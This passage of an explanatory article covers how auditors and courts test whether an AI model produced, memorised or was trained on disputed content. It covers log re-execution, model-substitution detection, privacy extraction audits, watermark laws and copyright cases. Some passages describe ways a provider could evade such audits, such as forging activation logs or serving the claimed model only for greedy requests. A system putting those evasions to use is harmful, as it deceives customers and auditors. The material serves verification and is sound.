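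In their *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that the statute contains no such requirement. Their examples differed from the originals only in ways that did not affect the meaning of the code, and under the judge's rule a single cosmetic change would be enough to escape liability. This is a serious objection for code, since a formatter makes such changes automatically. The plaintiffs also said that the defendants had conceded that the judge's reading was wrong.

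On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) on a different ground. It accepted that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury and so were entitled to sue. But it held that, on the plaintiffs' own account, Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices and does not remove notices from an existing copy. The court declined to consider a further theory, about how the companies handled the code when preparing it for training, because the plaintiffs had forfeited it. The appeal did not include two claims for breach of contract.

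The ruling makes similarity less decisive but still relevant. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting GitHub, notes that similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. The missing notice is weak evidence by itself. The plaintiffs' brief explains that the notice is usually at the top of a file, so a tool that completes a function halfway down would leave it out even if it had memorised the whole file.

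The courts decided all this on the allegations. No judge has yet had to weigh measurements of how often Copilot reproduces the plaintiffs' code, or how often another model that had never seen the code would write the same lines.

### What a sound test needs

A tester with a disputed function should start by finding out how common it is. One way is to count near-copies of its text and logic in public code, as Meeus and colleagues did. Another is to describe the task to several models and see how many write the same code. If the function is as common as insertion sort, the tester can stop there, because a match will not show where the code came from.

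The tester also needs a model that cannot have seen the function, such as a checkpoint from before its publication. This model should be about as good at programming as the model under test, but older models are usually worse. The tester can estimate the effect of skill by running both models on new functions from the same project that neither has seen. If the newer model assigns those functions 10⁵ times the probability the older one does, skill accounts for very little of a 10⁶²-fold gap on the library function. The tester should also compare behaviour using the same controls, since comparing text misses most restructured copies.

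The tester should also search for the original source. The plaintiff's function may have come from an older project, or another repository may offer the same code under a permissive licence. The tester can also compare the source's date with the model's training. If the library function turns up in one repository, published a year before the model's training ended, and only the model under test can complete it, the claim that the model was trained on it is well supported. But the repository is public, so the programmer accused of using Copilot's copy could have taken the function directly from there. To find out which happened, the tester would need a record of the session in which the code appeared.

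## Using the tests in audits

An audit turns a test score into a finding that someone will act on, such as "this picture came from that generator". Suppose a picture library screens 100,000 uploads, 100 of which came from one generator, using a test that flags 99% of that generator's pictures and 1% of all others. The test flags 99 of the generator's pictures and 999 of the other 99,900, so a flagged picture has only about a 9% chance (99 in 1,098) of having come from the generator.

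The calculation is shorter with odds:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

A flag from this test multiplies the odds by 99. In the library, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:10.

Suppose an investigator knows that one of three generators made a picture and has no reason to favour any of them. The odds for the generator under test start at 1 to 2, and the same flag raises them to 99 to 2, a probability of 98%. This assumes that the 1% rate applies to the other two generators. If one of them has the same autoencoder as the generator under test, the test flags pictures from both about equally often, and the probability falls to 50%. It falls further if the picture may have come from a source other than these three.

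A second test helps if it makes its mistakes on different pictures. Two independent tests with these rates would raise the library's 9% to 91%. AEDR and SpCon would not work well as a pair, because both test the same autoencoder and will often make mistakes on the same photographs.

A missing flag can also be weak evidence. On pictures from social platforms, SpCon caught only 40% of a generator's output when it had no pictures from the actual rival generators. At that detection rate, with three equally likely sources and a 1% false positive rate, an unflagged picture still has a 23% chance of having come from the tested generator, down from 33% before the test. An auditor should call that result inconclusive.

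### A protocol fixed in advance

A tester who tries several thresholds or prompts and reports the most striking result will find matches that mean nothing. The remedy is to settle the design before scoring the disputed item:

1. State which claim is at issue: possibility, ordinary use, training or occurrence.
2. Name the exact model version, the system prompt, the decoding scheme and the number of attempts. For an image generator, also find out which other models have the same autoencoder.
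3. Fix the threshold for a match, and a separate threshold for ruling the model out. Scores between the two are inconclusive.
4. Collect control items that resemble the disputed one in kind, length and editing. To test whether the model made an item, use items older than the model, which it cannot have produced. To test whether it trained on an item, use items newer than its training data.
5. Run the test on items that the model did produce, after putting them through similar editing, to find out how many it misses.
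6. Run the same test on rival models, and allow for the extra chances of a false match. With 20 models and a 1% false positive rate for each, there is an 18% chance that at least one innocent model matches.
7. Report every run, including failed searches and inconclusive scores.

The number of controls limits how strong the finding can be. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, a flagged picture from the library would have only a 50% chance of having been generated, and the tester needs at least 999 controls to certify a rate that low. The report should also give the test's two error rates separately from any assumption about the base rate, since the reader may know more about the other suspects than the auditor does.

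The company TokenRhythm Technologies followed much of this procedure in *API-TAIL* (2026), a test of whether a service secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. It fixed its thresholds and comparisons before scoring any answers from the services. It then required a false positive rate of at most 10% on each of 26 honest services, and the same verdict in at least 16 of 20 repeated calibrations. The highest rate was 6.9%, and the verdict was the same all 20 times.

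### Re-running a logged prompt

If the company kept a record of the session, an auditor can rerun it. This is the most direct check, but the auditor needs the weights, the full prompt (including any hidden system prompt), the decoding settings, the seed and the output.

Reruns can differ because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. That order depends on the hardware and on the other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different texts. Once two runs differ in one token, every later token may differ too.

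Their method, Token-DiFR, gets around this by not generating a new text:

1. Run the logged prompt and output through a trusted copy of the model by teacher forcing, to get the logits at every position.
2. Recreate the random numbers from the seed. Many servers use Gumbel-Max sampling, which adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a distribution that makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires.
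3. At each position, compute how far the logged token falls short of the winner.
4. Average these gaps, after capping the largest, and compare the average with honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

For a logged token *t*, the gap is

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t),$$

where *ℓ* stands for the logits, *g* for the random numbers and *T* for the temperature. Suppose that in the auditor's run "dog" has a total of 5.40 and "cat" 5.39. If the log has "cat", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the log has "fish", with a total of 1.40, the gap is 4.00, and something else must have gone on.

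Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR had almost perfect accuracy (AUROC above 0.999) in detecting a model whose weights had been cut to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A single short reply can't reveal them, because over 95% of tokens often still match despite the change. At 95% per token, User 58's four-token insult would match under the slightly wrong configuration about four times in five. Re-running the model could confirm that the logged prompt leads to the insult, but not which of two nearly identical configurations was running.

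A mismatch does not prove that a log is false. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. For weeks, it stopped Anthropic's service from picking the most probable tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A genuine log from those weeks would presumably fail a comparison with software that works correctly.

Companies can also store a compressed record of the model's activations while it writes. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and doesn't need the seed. But they point out that such records can't show how the text was produced. A company could write any text itself, run the model over it and store the activations, which would match perfectly. Token-DiFR makes this kind of forgery much harder, though a forger could still build a log around a prompt that asks the model to repeat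 the insult, which the auditor would at least see.

### Checking which model a service runs

A company that runs a model for paying customers can save money by secretly serving something cheaper. If the model's weights are public, a customer can request greedy answers and check them with Token-DiFR, without needing a seed. A dishonest company could evade this check by serving the right model only for greedy requests.

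Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare two sets of sampled answers, one from the service and one from the published weights. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions where the two have the same token. If *A* is the average count, the statistic is

$$A_{\text{service, service}} + A_{\text{weights, weights}} - 2A_{\text{service, weights}}.$$

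One test counts the positions at which two answers agree. It adds the average for two answers from the service to the average for two from the published weights, then subtracts twice the average for one of each. If the service runs the published model, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. If the averages are 9, 7 and 5, the result is 9 + 7 − 2 × 5 = 6. To see whether chance could explain a 6, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets many times, and recompute the result each time.

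With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false positive rate, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% for services that had compressed or watermarked the model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, some as much as a different model would. Only two of the nine companies involved had disclosed any change that would affect the answers.

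A difference doesn't prove that the company swapped the model, since it may have added a system prompt or changed the decoding settings. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns of false accusations for this reason. To reduce this risk, *API-TAIL* scores each answer by its average surprise minus entropy, the gap that Radvand and colleagues used for attribution. It then fits one temperature to the whole batch to account for changes that affect every answer, and counts the answers that still look unusual. The threshold is high enough that 16 to 19 legitimate configurations pass.

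When a service answered 10% of requests with another model, *API-TAIL* detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. Two older tests, including a version of Gao's, never detected it under the same calibration. But *API-TAIL* detected none of the 10% substitutions, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform with default settings.

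A closed model has no published weights to compare with, so statistical tests can only compare the service with its own past answers, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). That is true of the developer's own service, but when testing a reseller, the tester can use the developer's service as the reference. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes this method, with at most a few hundred output tokens per audit.

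Resellers need checking. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services that had been used for experiments in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed a check for the claimed model's characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time through Google and about 37% through the unofficial services. The researchers treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof.

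Cryptography could give customers of closed models something closer to re-execution. Under the scheme in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the company publishes a commitment, a code that fixes its weights, hidden prompts and settings without revealing them. After each answer, the company proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation fit the commitment, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. A proof for a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, took 450 seconds on a graphics card. At the default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. The check can therefore expose a company that routes whole answers to a cheaper model, but it wouldn't settle whether a model wrote one particular sentence.

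### Whether personal data can come out

Privacy regulators ask whether anyone can get personal data out of a model. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside data protection law. The chances of extracting people's data from the model and of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The board's list of attacks to test against includes membership inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction. In guidance from July 2025, the French regulator, the CNIL, asks developers to try such attacks and document the results. It also takes into account safeguards in the product around the model, such as output filters.

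This version of the possibility claim leaves out the copying prompt, because the question is what an attacker could learn. Controls still matter. If a firm's email addresses all take the form first name, dot, surname, a model can guess Jane Doe's address without having seen it. An auditor can check for this by testing the model on staff who joined after its training. If the model gets their addresses right just as often, it is probably guessing from the pattern.

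Meta's researchers released a toolkit for such audits, which Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, connect to the impact assessments that Article 35 of the EU's data protection regulation requires. It includes LiRA, RMIA and tests that try to extract or reconstruct personal data. It reports the result partly as an empirical epsilon, a measure taken from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a model. Leaving out a small correction term,

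$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

A test that catches 1% of the training items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others shows that epsilon is at least 2.3.

In a demonstration, Melis and colleagues ran LiRA on an image classifier trained on about 25,000 small pictures, using seven reference models. The full attack had an AUROC of 0.61 and an epsilon of 2.37, meaning that at a strict threshold it was about 11 times as likely to flag a training picture as a picture outside the training set. A version that takes less compute, which uses only reference models not trained on the picture, had an AUROC of 0.53 and an epsilon of 1.11, making it about three times as likely to flag a training picture. An auditor who ran only this version would have badly underestimated the leak. These audits give a lower limit on what a model reveals, so a low score supports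 a claim of anonymity only if the attack was strong.

### Logs, watermarks and the laws that require marks

A log or watermark gives more direct evidence of origin than any of these tests, if someone set it up before the item appeared.

| Evidence | What must exist beforehand | What it can support | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session log | A record that the company kept | The occurrence claim, especially if re-execution agrees | The company may delete or alter it |
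| Watermark | A mark that the developer adds during generation | That the marked generator made the item | Editing may remove it, and a forger may copy it |
| Test after the fact | Nothing but access to the model | The possibility or training claim, and sometimes the likely source | False matches, close relatives and edited items |

Wang and colleagues note that watermarking requires control over the model or its sampling, so it can't trace the output of models already in circulation without a watermark. Anyone who runs an open model can usually switch the watermark off. However, a developer who picks the secret key at random can calculate the false positive rate, for the same reason that a publisher who plants a random number can.

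Two laws now require marks on AI-generated content. One is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires companies to mark such content in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give generators already on the market until 2 December. Meta committed in July to the accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary. The Act only requires marks to show that content is AI-made, which is not enough for an auditor to identify the model.

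California's AI Transparency Act, in force since the same day in August, goes further. It applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. Where feasible, these companies must embed a hidden mark that gives the company's name, the system and its version, and the time of creation. They must also offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether their system made or altered a file. For an unedited picture from a large company, the tool may settle the occurrence claim in seconds. If it finds nothing, the company's system may still have made the picture before August 2026, or the mark may have been lost since.

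### What auditors get to see

The weights, logits and logs belong to the company under audit, and until recently outsiders rarely saw any of them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

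OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with rules on what they may see and a right to explain publicly the limits of their work. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive.

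These assessors study risk and alignment, and nobody has appointed them to trace disputed outputs. Anthropic's exceptions would also matter a good deal in a tracing audit, because users' sessions are customer data and which models share a component is an architectural detail. An auditor without access can still ask the company to run the test, but should submit the disputed item in a batch of controls without revealing which item is disputed.

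## Using the tests in liability disputes

A copyright owner can accuse an AI developer of three things: copying the work to train a model, making a model that itself contains a copy, and producing outputs that copy the work. Each accusation needs different evidence. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, most of them about training.

| Accusation | Tests that bear on it | What the law has to decide |
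|---|---|---|
| Copying for training | Membership inference, extraction | Whether an exception such as fair use applies, and which country's law governs |
| A copy in the model | Extraction, and likelihoods compared with controls | Whether encoded information counts as a copy if it is hard to get out |
| An infringing output | Repeated prompting, searches of session logs | How similar is too similar, and whether the developer or the user is responsible |

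### Copying for training

The tests matter least when a developer is accused of training on someone's work, because a lawsuit usually brings out better evidence. In the Munich case, both sides agreed that all nine song lyrics were in OpenAI's training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by Richard Kadrey and other authors, the court record shows that Meta trained Llama on their books. A membership test is more useful to an owner who is still deciding whether to sue.

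Even a perfect membership test can't show where the copying took place. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the time of the trial that it had no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned that part of its case. Stability's witnesses had testified that all the training took place on cloud servers abroad, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

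Courts also disagree about whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. Two US judges held in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, though one of them, in *Kadrey*, stressed that the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. In another case that year, a judge rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research service. Membership tests could not have settled any of these cases, because it was already known what the developers had used.

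### GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty v. Stability AI

In November 2025, a German court and an English court gave opposite answers on whether a model contains a copy, and they had very different evidence.

GEMA's lawyers put their short questions to GPT-4 and to custom chatbots built on GPT-4o, using several accounts, and filed the answers side by side with the original lyrics. The answers were altered versions of the lyrics. GEMA said that the models contained the complete texts and that the random choice of tokens had introduced the errors. OpenAI replied that the answers were too inconsistent to prove the lyrics were in the model, and that probabilities between words arise only when the model processes a prompt.

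The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held that comparing the original lyrics with the answer to a simple prompt was enough to establish memorisation. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the judges ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the lyrics. They then held that memorisation is a reproduction under German copyright law, even though nobody could point to a separate file in the weights, because a user can make the lyrics visible with technical help. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court accepted that the legal exception for text and data mining covers copies made while compiling training data, but held that it does not cover the training itself.

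The factual finding is sound for long passages because the prompts were short, the lawyers had turned off web search in the custom chatbots, and nobody disputed the training data. A stricter test would have included lyrics written after the models were trained and a count of failed attempts. These additions would have mattered little for a full verse, but a good deal for a single matching line in an otherwise invented answer.

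The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in its chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the High Court had to answer a narrower question because Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs. That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" that someone else made. Getty did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its photographs. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Getty argued something can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, finding that the weights do not store the training images, so neither the model nor its outputs were infringing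 copies.

The model's size supports her finding for most images. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who said in 2022 that the company had turned two billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, and even a small thumbnail takes thousands. The model could still have memorised a few images, and researchers did extract near-copies of training images from diffusion models in 2023. Getty could have looked for such cases by prompting the model with its own captions and comparing the results with photographs taken after the training. Inversion would not have helped, because an autoencoder can rebuild many photographs that the model has never seen.

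The two courts could both be right about the facts, because OpenAI's models produced recognisable lyrics on request, whereas nobody asked the London court to find that Stable Diffusion had memorised a particular photograph.

Getty won a small part of its case. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with Getty's watermark, and CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes a trade mark victory limited to versions 1 and 2. For that part, the judge had to consider what UK users would actually get from the model, which is the ordinary-use claim.

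### Appeals and rulings in 2026

Shepherd and Wedderburn report that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith let Getty appeal because she accepted that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on this point. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, she refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks and made clear that her court had not ruled on the training claim that Getty withdrew. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. There seems to have been no other ruling in 2026 on whether an image generator contains copies.

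On 31 July 2026 the Munich court that had ruled against OpenAI also ruled against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. Its order (LG München I, 2026) covers five songs and the chorus of a sixth. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union, lists four infringements: copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The court applied US law to the training and rejected fair use because Suno had got round YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

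On memorisation, the judges heard about academic research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail. Lemley and Cooper point out that the comparison is limited, because a JPEG gives the same picture every time someone opens it, while a model may reproduce a song on one attempt and write something else on the next.

A case before the European Union's highest court over answers from Google's chatbot Gemini may soon settle part of the liability question. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright. The judges don't have to follow that advice.

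### Lemley and Cooper's test of easy extraction

No US court has yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. Judges have rejected the broader theory that training a model on protected works is enough to make the model infringing, and the *Kadrey* judge called that theory "nonsensical".

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to say that a model contains a copy only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a brief moment. They apply this to three situations:

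- Llama 3.1 70B reproduces *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short opening snippet, the same way every time. They think a court would probably find a copy in the model, or something close enough to one.
- The same model does not reproduce *Sandman Slim* even after thousands of attempts. They see no copy in any meaningful legal sense, at least with current extraction methods.
- Some works come out only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Here they think there is probably no copy, because the model holds ingredients that yield the work only in the right combination.

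The last situation is the difficult one, and their example is a prompt that produces the work with a probability of 0.1%, or once in 1,000 attempts. The other 999 texts were surely not stored in the model, since a model that stored everything it could write would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. On this view, the one infringing text was not stored either, and the model created it when it produced the output.

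If a model produces a memorised text once in 1,000 attempts, each of the other 999 texts may have a probability of only one in 100 million. Another 1,000 attempts would probably produce the memorised text again, while the other 999 texts would be new. The memorised text is far more probable than any of the others, which makes it harder to argue that the model doesn't contain it.

The decoding scheme makes the problem worse. A 50-token passage in which each token has a probability of 87% is generated about once in 1,000 attempts under random sampling, but every time under greedy decoding. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that deterministic methods can often extract text with a probability this low. Whether text is "easy to extract" therefore depends on who is extracting it and with what settings, and a court that adopted their test would have to specify both.

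If a model contains a copy of a text, its developer needs a legal defence even if no user ever sees that text, and everyone who downloads open weights makes another copy. US courts can also order infringing copies destroyed, and *The New York Times* has asked for this in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Lemley and Cooper see two possible defences. A court might treat a copy that users can't practically reach as trivial, although this would extend existing law, or it might find that the copy is fair use. They would prefer a rule based only on outputs but don't think current law provides one.

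They disclose that Lemley represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. Their preferred rule would favour developers, but under their reading of current law, Llama 3.1 70B would probably be a copy of *Harry Potter*.

### The view that encoding is enough

Others say that if the weights encode a work, the model contains a copy, even if the work is hard to extract. The US Copyright Office took this position in 2025, reasoning that weights are stored in a lasting form and so is anything contained in them. Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no cases for this. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann had earlier argued that a model able to generate long verbatim passages of a book contains those passages. The Munich court reasoned similarly, although the lyrics in that case were also easy to extract.

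The best argument for this view rests on facts that Lemley and Cooper accept. They say that memorised data is in the model whether or not anyone can extract it, and that US courts have found infringement in copies that nobody ever used. A book in a locked safe is still a copy, so it isn't obvious why difficulty of access should matter. They answer that having enough information to produce a text is different from having the text in a lasting form.

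The two views can lead to different results for the same book. By the standard of matched controls, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but with 100,000 attempts per passage a user could reliably get only 12.3% of it word for word. Under the encoding view, the larger figure would be the extent of the copy. Under Lemley and Cooper's view, even the smaller figure might be too high. Testing cannot settle which view is right, because the dispute is over what the word "copy" means.

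In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the Munich court treated an incidental effect of training as copying and so undermined the EU's exception for text and data mining. Adi Haviv and colleagues similarly propose keeping memorisation and copyright separate. Lemley and Cooper are sympathetic to this proposal as policy but doubt that it is the law in the United States.

### How the parties tested outputs in two US cases

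In *Kadrey v. Meta*, expert witnesses used prompts designed to make Llama reproduce its training data. Judge Vince Chhabria noted in his June 2025 ruling that even these prompts produced no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. He concluded that Llama could not reproduce enough of the books to matter, and so rejected the argument that it might replace them in the market. Cooper and colleagues later estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. The two results are compatible because the estimate's threshold for memorisation is low enough to include passages that are far too improbable for a user to obtain.

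When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached to its complaint 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles almost word for word. It had typically given the model the opening of an article and let it continue. In another example, a user made an ordinary request, saying they could not get past the paywall and asking ChatGPT to type out the first paragraph. The complaint also includes answers from products that search the web, but these are not evidence of what the model memorised.

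OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the *Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that included parts of the articles. The *Times* answered that it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

Nobody gets hundreds of consecutive words of a newspaper article by coincidence, even in 50,000 attempts, so the objection that the outputs took many attempts does little to weaken the claim that GPT-4 had memorised the articles. It is much stronger against the claim that ordinary users get articles this way. Lemley and Cooper call it regurgitation when training data comes out without anyone trying to extract it, and they note that researchers have rarely studied how often that happens.

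Chat logs can show directly whether a model produced a given output. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The news publishers suing OpenAI wanted the logs partly to answer its accusation that they had manufactured their evidence.

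A random sample of 20 million conversations can measure rare events. If one conversation in a million contained a long passage from a *Times* article, the sample would include about 20 of them. If the sample contained none, the true rate would very probably be below about one in 6.7 million. On a service with a billion conversations a day, that could still mean up to 150 a day. The experts would have to exclude conversations in which the user had pasted in the article, for example to ask for a summary. They would also have to check whether OpenAI changed its filters during the period, since a rate measured after a change is weak evidence of what users saw before it.

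Copyright also covers copies that are similar without being identical. US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", partly from the point of view of an ordinary reader or listener. In 2025 a New York court declined to dismiss authors' claims that some of ChatGPT's answers were too similar to their books. Ahmed and colleagues did not count GPT-4.1's scenes with the characters and plot of *A Game of Thrones* as extraction, but those scenes could raise this question. A search for 50 identical tokens would miss them, and would flag copyright notices and quotations that don't belong to the author.

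An output must still be similar to a particular work to infringe it. In May 2026 a New York judge dismissed a claim against Uncharted Labs, which makes the music generator Udio. The claim treated Udio's outputs as infringing just because the company had trained the model on the original recordings.

### From "the model can output it" to "the defendant is liable"

Plaintiffs sometimes argue that a developer is liable because its model can output their work. The argument needs several more premises:

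1. **Some prompt makes the model output the work.** A tester can prove this by running the prompt. It has little value if the prompt contains the work or if an algorithm found the prompt by searching for one that gives the work.
2. **The text comes from the model's weights.** Tests help most with this premise, provided that web search is off and the tester also runs controls.
3. **The model learned it from the owner's work.** Extracting a long passage is strong evidence for this, but the model may have learned a short or common phrase elsewhere. The premise matters legally because copyright does not forbid someone from independently creating the same thing.
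4. **The output, or the model itself, is a copy in the legal sense.** The law decides this. Tests can report how many words match and how probable they are, but not how many words are enough. The claim may also require more than copying, as the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* found when they sued over missing copyright notices.
5. **Copying happened in a place and at a time that the claim covers.** Records and witnesses decide this. If the claim concerns what users received, session logs are the best evidence. If it concerns the model, the location of the servers may matter, and Getty's training claim failed for lack of evidence about it.
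6. **The developer is responsible, and not the user.** The law decides this too, but evidence about the prompt can be important, as it was in Munich, where the simplicity of GEMA's prompts left the responsibility with OpenAI.
7. **No exception applies.** Courts mostly decide this on other grounds, such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Output tests can still contribute, as they did in *Kadrey*, where the small amount of text that came out counted against the authors.

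The tests are strongest on the second and third premises, and a developer can concede both and still win on the others.

### Disputes over what a chatbot said

Outside copyright, the dispute is often about the output itself. The claimant may have no original work to compare it with, in which case extraction and membership inference don't help. In a defamation case, for example, the claimant has to show that the chatbot made the false statement to someone.

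Tests are unnecessary when there is a good record of the conversation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued. Whether ChatGPT had given that answer was not at issue. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about its limits, he had not believed the answer, and Walters had not shown fault or damages.

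In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger gave a Canadian tribunal a screenshot in which the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the wrong answer and ordered it to compensate him. The screenshot was enough without stronger evidence because the airline did not dispute what the chatbot had written.

A developer that does dispute a screenshot can check its own records. The Munich judgment notes that OpenAI stores registered users' chats and lets them share a chat through a public link. A link that opens the conversation on OpenAI's servers is harder to forge than an image, although the user may still have led the chatbot to the answer in an earlier chat or through custom instructions. Without a record, the developer can only try to reproduce the answer or search for a prompt that produces it, and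 neither method is conclusive.

Reproducing the answer may also be impossible because the company has changed its product. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of his own children. By then ChatGPT had started searching the web for information about people, and it no longer gave that answer. Anyone testing whether ChatGPT could have produced it would have needed the older version.

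GEMA also claimed in its lawsuit that ChatGPT made false statements about the songwriters by presenting altered lyrics as theirs. The court dismissed that claim, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

### Whether courts will accept the tests

No published ruling appears to have admitted or excluded evidence from an inversion search or a membership inference test. In the cases above, the parties relied on prompting, text comparison, company records and testimony.

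The Munich judgment comes closest to discussing such tests. Its statement of facts says that researchers without access to the training data can tell whether an output contains memorised content by combining measures such as perplexity and entropy. This overstates the research, since those measures need suitable controls and often fail on texts that appeared only once in the training data. The court didn't rely on them. Under section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, judges weigh the evidence freely and decide whether it convinces them, and here a comparison of the lyrics was enough.

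German judges can also find a test unconvincing, as the Frankfurt court did with the AI detector's score in the dispute over a singer's lyric.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert in US federal court has to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider: whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that govern its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

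The tests would probably fare differently under these criteria:

- **Extraction with controls** should do well. The other side can run the same prompts, and the controls give an error rate for that kind of text.
- **Membership inference on a single document** is much more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider can't establish its false positive rate for a commercial model, and a lawyer could quote them.
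- **Autoencoder tests on images** have published error rates, but mostly for clean files and a fixed set of generators. An expert would have to show that the rates hold for a picture that has been through a messaging app, and would have to say which other models share the autoencoder.
- **Prompt inversion** has error rates from experiments with known prompts. Those don't show how often a search would find a matching prompt for a forgery.

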